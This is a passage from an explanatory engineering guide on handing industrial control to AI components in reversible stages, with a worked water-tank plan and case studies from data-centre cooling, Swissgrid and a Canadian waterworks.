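In the middle rows, the automatic controller mainly gains time. The PID controller takes over the valve without a jump and holds the level while the operator takes the quarter or half hour that Bainbridge's operators needed. It cannot detect that a main has burst or that the river has changed, so somebody still has to come and look. In the last two rows, the person arrives after the outcome is settled, so a written instruction to "revert to manual control" gives no protection in the first minutes. In these cases, the utility needs a second automatic controller that it has tested under load.

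## Introducing AI in steps that can be undone

Staff should test a second controller before they need it, and the safest time is while the AI component still controls very little. Engineers can arrange this by giving the component authority in stages. A deployment is revertible if, at every stage, the operator has shown by testing that it can return to the previous arrangement within a known time.

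Restoring the physical system can take much longer than transferring control. In the scheduler example, when the AI component lets the tank on the hill fall to 1.5 metres in the evening, the PLC can hand the valve back in a fraction of a second. But the tank refills at 0.4 metres an hour, so it needs almost four hours to reach 3 metres. With a lower limit of 2.5 metres, refilling takes 75 minutes. Narrow limits therefore shorten recovery as well as reducing the harm from a bad command.

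Having a safe fallback does not always mean having a previous arrangement to return to. A closed inlet, for example, could not serve the town for the three months it might take to repair a model.

### A plan for the tank

The figures in this plan are illustrative. The AI component's purpose is to save electricity by pumping at cheap hours.

| Stage | At the water tank | Evidence needed to advance | Event that forces a step back |
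|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 4 weeks | The model runs a simulated tank through ten years of recorded demand | The level stays between 0.8 and 4 metres, and pumping costs fall by at least 5% | Any breach sends the model back to training |
| Equipment in the test loop, 2 weeks | The real PLC and AI computer run a simulated tank | The PLC changes to PID control in all 200 staged faults | One missed transfer |
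| Shadow mode, 8 weeks | The model receives live readings, but its commands do not reach the valve | Engineers can explain every command that differs from the PID controller's by more than 20 points | A command outside the limits, or a new sensor |
| Advice, 8 weeks | The model recommends a target level twice a day | Operators follow at least 100 of 112 recommendations and record why they refused the others | An operator has to reverse advice already followed |
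| Direct control with narrow limits, 13 weeks | The model works the valve on alternate nights, between 2.5 and 3.5 metres | Measured savings, and a smooth return to PID control every morning | A level outside the limits, or below 3 metres at the start of the peak |
| Wider limits and more sites | The model may go down to 1.5 metres, at three tanks, then ten, then all | Three months at each step without a forced return | The same fault at two sites returns every site to PID control |

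The 200 staged faults include cut cables, frozen readings and late messages. If the PLC handles all of them, the engineers can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1.5% of similar faults, but the tests give little evidence about other kinds of fault.

When a component has to step back, it should return to the last stage whose evidence still holds. If a new level sensor is installed, the component returns to shadow mode, because the bench tests of the PLC remain valid. After a missed transfer, it returns to the bench, even if the model has chosen its commands well. Official guidance recommends thresholds for stepping back but supplies none, so the utility should write down these events and their numerical thresholds beforehand, because staff who have just seen three months of savings will be reluctant to set strict ones.

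### Tests before the AI has authority

Testing controllers in simulation is cheap, but the simulation's errors can be as large as the benefit engineers hope to measure. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a digital twin of a data centre's cooling system, a simulation that engineers keep updating to match plant data. They trained many controllers in it, discarded those that wasted energy or broke the temperature limits, and compared the rest. The best used 4.09% less energy than conventional rule-based control. The twin's predictions of total cooling power were wrong by 1.86% on average, almost half that saving. Some of the error probably affects both controllers equally and cancels out, but only a trial on the real plant could confirm the saving.

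A further weakness of simulators trained on plant records is that the associations they learn may not reflect cause and effect. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) gives this warning about its own simulator. At a waterworks, for example, operators add more coagulant when the river is muddy. A model trained on their records might treat high doses as a cause of cloudy water and recommend a lower dose when the water needs more.

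Testing with real equipment removes some of this doubt. In December 2025, National Grid and its partners tested software that adjusts a London data centre's electricity use. The test used 96 real processors and simulated grid emergencies. The team staged more than 200 events in five days, and the software cut demand by more than a third in under a minute. The result covers only one small cluster, but the simulations let the team test the software's response without waiting for a real grid failure.

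Shadow mode then adds live data. It is good at exposing missing readings, wrong units, late outputs and strange commands, and the utility can end it at any time without affecting the tank. Its major limitation is that the AI component's commands are not carried out, so their effects cannot be observed. Suppose the component outputs a command for an 80% opening at 2 a.m. while the PID controller holds the valve at 50%. The level at 3 a.m. results from the 50% opening, so the utility cannot use it to see what an 80% opening would have done.

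Shadow mode can hide a serious defect, as Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) found in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Their records came from a controller with fixed rules, which hardly ever changed some settings. Models trained on these records often predicted energy use well without using those settings at all. Such a model would look accurate in shadow mode but be useless for control. The team therefore wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. One test raised and lowered a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit and compared the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected. For the tank, an equivalent test would check that a higher level never makes the model open the inlet further.

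### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

In the best-known staged introduction, the AI company DeepMind and its owner, Google, began in 2016 with a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators, who checked them and carried them out. Google reported cutting cooling energy by up to 40%. Critics objected that the claim lacked peer review and that others could not reproduce it, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

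The operators learned from the advice, for instance that spreading the load over more equipment saves energy, but carrying it out took too much effort. They asked whether the system could make the changes itself. By August 2018 it was doing so in several data centres, as described by Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Control worked in a five-minute cycle:

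1. The system sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud.
2. The networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discarded settings that broke the operators' safety limits or in which it had low confidence, and chose the most economical of the rest.
4. The data centre's own control system checked the choice against a separate set of limits before applying it.

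Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, four of which are for taking control back from the AI. The system left AI control automatically if it broke a safety limit, the transfer was smooth, conventional rules were available as a backup, and operators could override the AI at any time. The other four were continuous monitoring, constant communication with the site, the double check of each action and the estimate of confidence. The engineers also kept the AI within narrow limits, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the limits later.

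The reported improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% at the launch of direct control to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million examples in that time. But they compared the system with the sites' own past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may account for part of the gain. The design allowed operators to leave AI control, but Gamble and Gao do not report how often they did so or how long the sites then ran without it, so the published evidence does not show how well the return worked.

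Operators commonly complain about the effort involved at the advice stage. In the treatment plants covered by *Development and Deployment of Data-Driven Optimization Models in Full-Scale Wastewater Treatment Plants*, operators carried out 54% of the recommendations, saving an estimated $1.5 million. That saving came only from the recommendations they chose to follow. If the other 46% included bad advice, operators would no longer be there to reject it under direct control, so engineers need to know why operators refused each recommendation before making the switch.

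### Cooling trials since then

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, later tested a similar system at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months, the AI and the conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers compared only hours with similar temperature and load, and left out the first two hours after each change of controller. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept to the comfort limits about as well as the conventional controller. These savings are smaller than Google's, but they come from a much better comparison, and the conventional controller used rules that Trane had tuned beforehand. Because the controllers alternated, each building returned to its old one every second day. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly classes the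 work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

The clearest example of widening control in steps comes from a Chinese data centre. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first tested their models on past data and inspected the proposed commands without applying them. The data centre's operator then let the models control four cooling units in each of two server rooms, and left the rest under PID control. After good results, it allowed six units, and finally all of them. The savings below are reductions in the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers'.

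| Units under AI control | Saving in room A | Saving in room B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% to 18% | 14% |
| 6 | 16% | 16% |
| All (11 in A, 10 in B) | 21% | 20% |

Putting four units under AI control achieved about three quarters of the final saving. In one test, the AI controlled a room's four units for 14 days, and then the team tested the return to PID control for another 14. They ran the system for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 without breaking a temperature limit. By the usual calculation for failure-free tests, that supports a rate of fewer than one violation in about 670 hours, or four weeks. Much rarer failures would probably not have appeared in that time.

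Commercial use has grown faster than evidence of this quality. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that operators increasingly use AI for cooling, but that the reported savings are often not comparable and may poorly predict savings at other sites. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments lags behind algorithm development.

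### A national grid and a small waterworks

Switzerland's grid operator, Swissgrid, moved from an AI tool that advised staff to one that runs automatically. It buys and activates control energy, the power a grid operator calls on at short notice when generation and consumption do not match. According to Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, control-room staff distrusted the original advisory tool and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help operate it. The teams then decided to "simply give it a try" and introduced a fully automatic version between January and May 2025. Operators still check the results regularly.

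The measured results are good, but they have several causes. Swissgrid (2026) reports that activations of secondary control energy, one type of this reserve, fell by 22% between the first ten months of 2024 and the same period of 2025. It credits the AI with only part of the fall, and better solar forecasts also reduced the need for control energy. Swissinfo puts the AI's saving at €20 million for the year. Swissgrid's procurement costs fell by far more, from 684.5 million to 462.6 million Swiss francs, and Swissgrid (2026) attributes this drop mainly to improved purchasing and the AI together.

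Steiner's account does not describe a trial return to manual activation. Such a trial would be useful because Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* states that the task exceeds what people can analyse in real time. Staff activated energy by hand for decades, so they can presumably still do it at higher cost, but this becomes less certain every year. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* recommends restricting AI that affects the balancing of US grids, the function that Swissgrid has partly automated.

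Other grid operators are at earlier stages. California's grid operator began piloting a generative AI tool for managing planned outages in July 2025 (Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025)), and by September 2026 the supplier, OATI, described it as in production. Britain's grid operator, NESO, is still designing its AI dispatch system. Its *The Volta programme* includes a phased plan for integration and a separate project for verification.

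In Drayton Valley, a town in Alberta, Canada, a pilot of AI-controlled coagulant dosing cut chemical use by 13% and the water wasted in cleaning filters by 15% (Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations*). The software changes the dosing setpoints within limits that operators manage (RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*). Operators previously adjusted the dose by hand. The software is easy to switch off, but going back to manual dosing works only if somebody at the plant still knows the right dose.

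### Fixed versions and a way back to them

To go back to an earlier model, engineers need to know exactly which model they had. A version should include the weights and everything that affects their use: the sensor scaling, the software, the PLC limits and the PID settings. Engineers number the whole package and then leave the package unchanged. Any change, even a corrected sensor scale, makes a new version.

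Each new version has to pass the same acceptance tests before it gets any authority. At the tank, these would be the ten simulated years, the proofs about the valve opening, the staged faults, and a comparison of the new version's outputs with the previous version's on a set of recorded inputs. Engineers should expect differences after retraining, but they should look at the largest ones. A new version that passes might spend two weeks in shadow mode instead of eight.

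The last accepted version stays on the controller, ready to load. If the new one malfunctions, the PLC first switches control of the valve to the PID controller, and an engineer then loads the old model and checks it in shadow mode. This order matters because the old model may fail too, for instance if new building work has muddied the river and made both versions inaccurate. An old model can also become unusable if it needs readings from a sensor that the utility has since replaced, so the utility should load and retest it after every equipment change.

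Frequent learning makes this difficult. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so their three-month result applies to the training procedure and the many models it produced, not to any single version. The company behind the Drayton Valley pilot launched a product in 2026 that keeps adapting in service, according to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*. Operators can always take manual control. To keep the live version fixed, a utility could let a copy learn in shadow mode, freeze it once a month, and promote it only if it passes testing. Zhan and colleagues' system, which engineers can retrain every few months, fits this pattern well.

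A frozen model may handle changes in the plant badly for weeks. Luo and colleagues, for example, saw chillers lose efficiency as dirt built up and recover immediately after cleaning, and saw sensor readings jump after recalibration. For a component that controls a valve, slightly lower savings are still usually preferable to a model nobody has tested.

With a hosted model, the supplier controls the versions, so the operator has to secure the same protections by contract:

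- The supplier names an exact version and does not alter it under the same name.
- It gives notice of withdrawal that is longer than the time needed to test a replacement. At the tank, the four stages before direct control take 22 weeks, so three months' notice would be too short.
- It keeps the old and new versions available together during that period, so that the operator can compare them and go back.
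- It provides a copy that the operator can run on site if the service ends, or the operator plans to return to conventional control.

Many suppliers will refuse the last term, and small utilities have little power to insist. Nor would any contract have kept the two Anthropic models available in June 2026, when the company suspended them because of government export controls. The plant's previous arrangement therefore still has to work without any version of the model.

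### How the way back disappears

A deployment can stop being revertible without anyone deciding that it should. This happens most simply when the old controller is removed. For example, a contractor replaces the tank's PLC after eight years and leaves out the PID program because nobody has used it. It can also happen when the program remains but a new inlet valve moves twice as fast, so the old settings make the level swing. To prevent this, the utility can list the PID controller as equipment in service and retune it whenever the valve, pump or sensor changes. Each retuning takes perhaps a day of an engineer's time.

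The staff also change, as experienced operators' skills fade and people who never had those skills gradually join the plant. If a tenth of the operators leave each year and their replacements learn only with the AI running, about 41% of the team will have no experience without it after five years. These newcomers may also lack local knowledge that is missing from the model. One of RLCore's founders gives the example of an American football game. An operator knows the game will raise the load on the plant, but the software does not account for this.

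The third cause is the hardest to see because it looks like success. Suppose the morning peak lowers the tank by 0.5 metres an hour for four hours. The PID controller starts the peak at 3 metres and ends it with 1 metre left. The AI component predicts demand and starts at 3.6 metres, so the utility feels able to connect a new housing estate, and the peak then lowers the tank by 0.8 metres an hour. With the AI component, 0.4 metres remain at the end. The PID controller is unchanged, but under it the tank would now run dry after three and three quarter hours, so it can no longer supply the town through the peak.

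Here the fix is to raise the PID controller's setpoint to 4 metres, which leaves 0.8 metres after the peak. Other plants may not have such an easy fix. A grid operator that used AI to load its lines more heavily might have to build another line, or accept having to cut off customers when the AI is off. The general rule is to calculate the plant's capacity without the AI and approve new demand against that figure. The operator then gives up some of the extra capacity the AI could have provided.

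Regularly operating with the AI off tests all three conditions at once. Luo and colleagues turned the AI off on alternate days, which gave up about half the possible savings. That is reasonable for a three-month trial but too expensive to continue indefinitely. Turning it off one day a fortnight gives up about 7%. If the tank's AI component saves £20,000 a year, that is about £1,400 a year, plus some staff time.

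An hour without the AI would be too short, because it would mostly test the water level that the AI left behind. Luo and colleagues similarly had to discard the first two hours after each change. A few of the days without the AI should fall in the busiest weeks, with an engineer present and the AI component ready to resume, because a quiet Sunday in April reveals nothing about capacity in August. Where the previous arrangement was manual, as at Drayton Valley, operators should choose the doses themselves and compare them with the AI's only afterwards. Days without the AI also show whether it still saves anything, which a comparison with the plant's performance years ago cannot do.

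### The price of going slowly

Staff who have to wait can fairly object that caution costs money. At Swissgrid, a saving of €20 million a year means that each month of delay forgoes about €1.7 million. The planned trial at one tank takes eight months, which forgoes at most £13,500 at that site, but about £580,000 if 43 similar tanks are waiting for the result.

Delay can also reduce safety. Suppose each of the 43 tanks overflows once in 20 years under its current controls, and the AI component would halve that rate. Waiting eight months would then allow about 0.7 extra overflows. Now suppose there is a chance p that the model has a hidden flaw that would flood every site where it is installed before anyone could react. The expected number of overflows from the flaw is 43p if the model is installed everywhere at once, but only p if it starts at one tank, provided the first tank reveals the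 flaw. The slow plan is safer if p is above about 1.7%. An operator with strong evidence from similar plants might reasonably believe that p is lower, but 1.7% seems optimistic for a new model at a utility with no experience of AI.

Zhan and colleagues' results weaken the objection about savings, because controlling four units produced most of the benefit. Much of the waiting is also avoidable. A utility can run shadow mode at all 43 tanks at once, since shadow mode affects none of them, and find unusual sites early. It can also shorten a stage whose effects are easy to undo and use the time saved for one whose effects are harder to undo. If operators ignore the advice because following it takes a lot of work, adding staff for two months, as at Swissgrid, may produce better evidence than skipping the stage.

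A failed introduction of AI can waste more time than a slow one. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions in data centres fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024, largely because operators were more aware of new points of failure and of decisions they could not understand. Operators have less reason to fear these problems if they have seen the old controller take over smoothly every second morning for three months.
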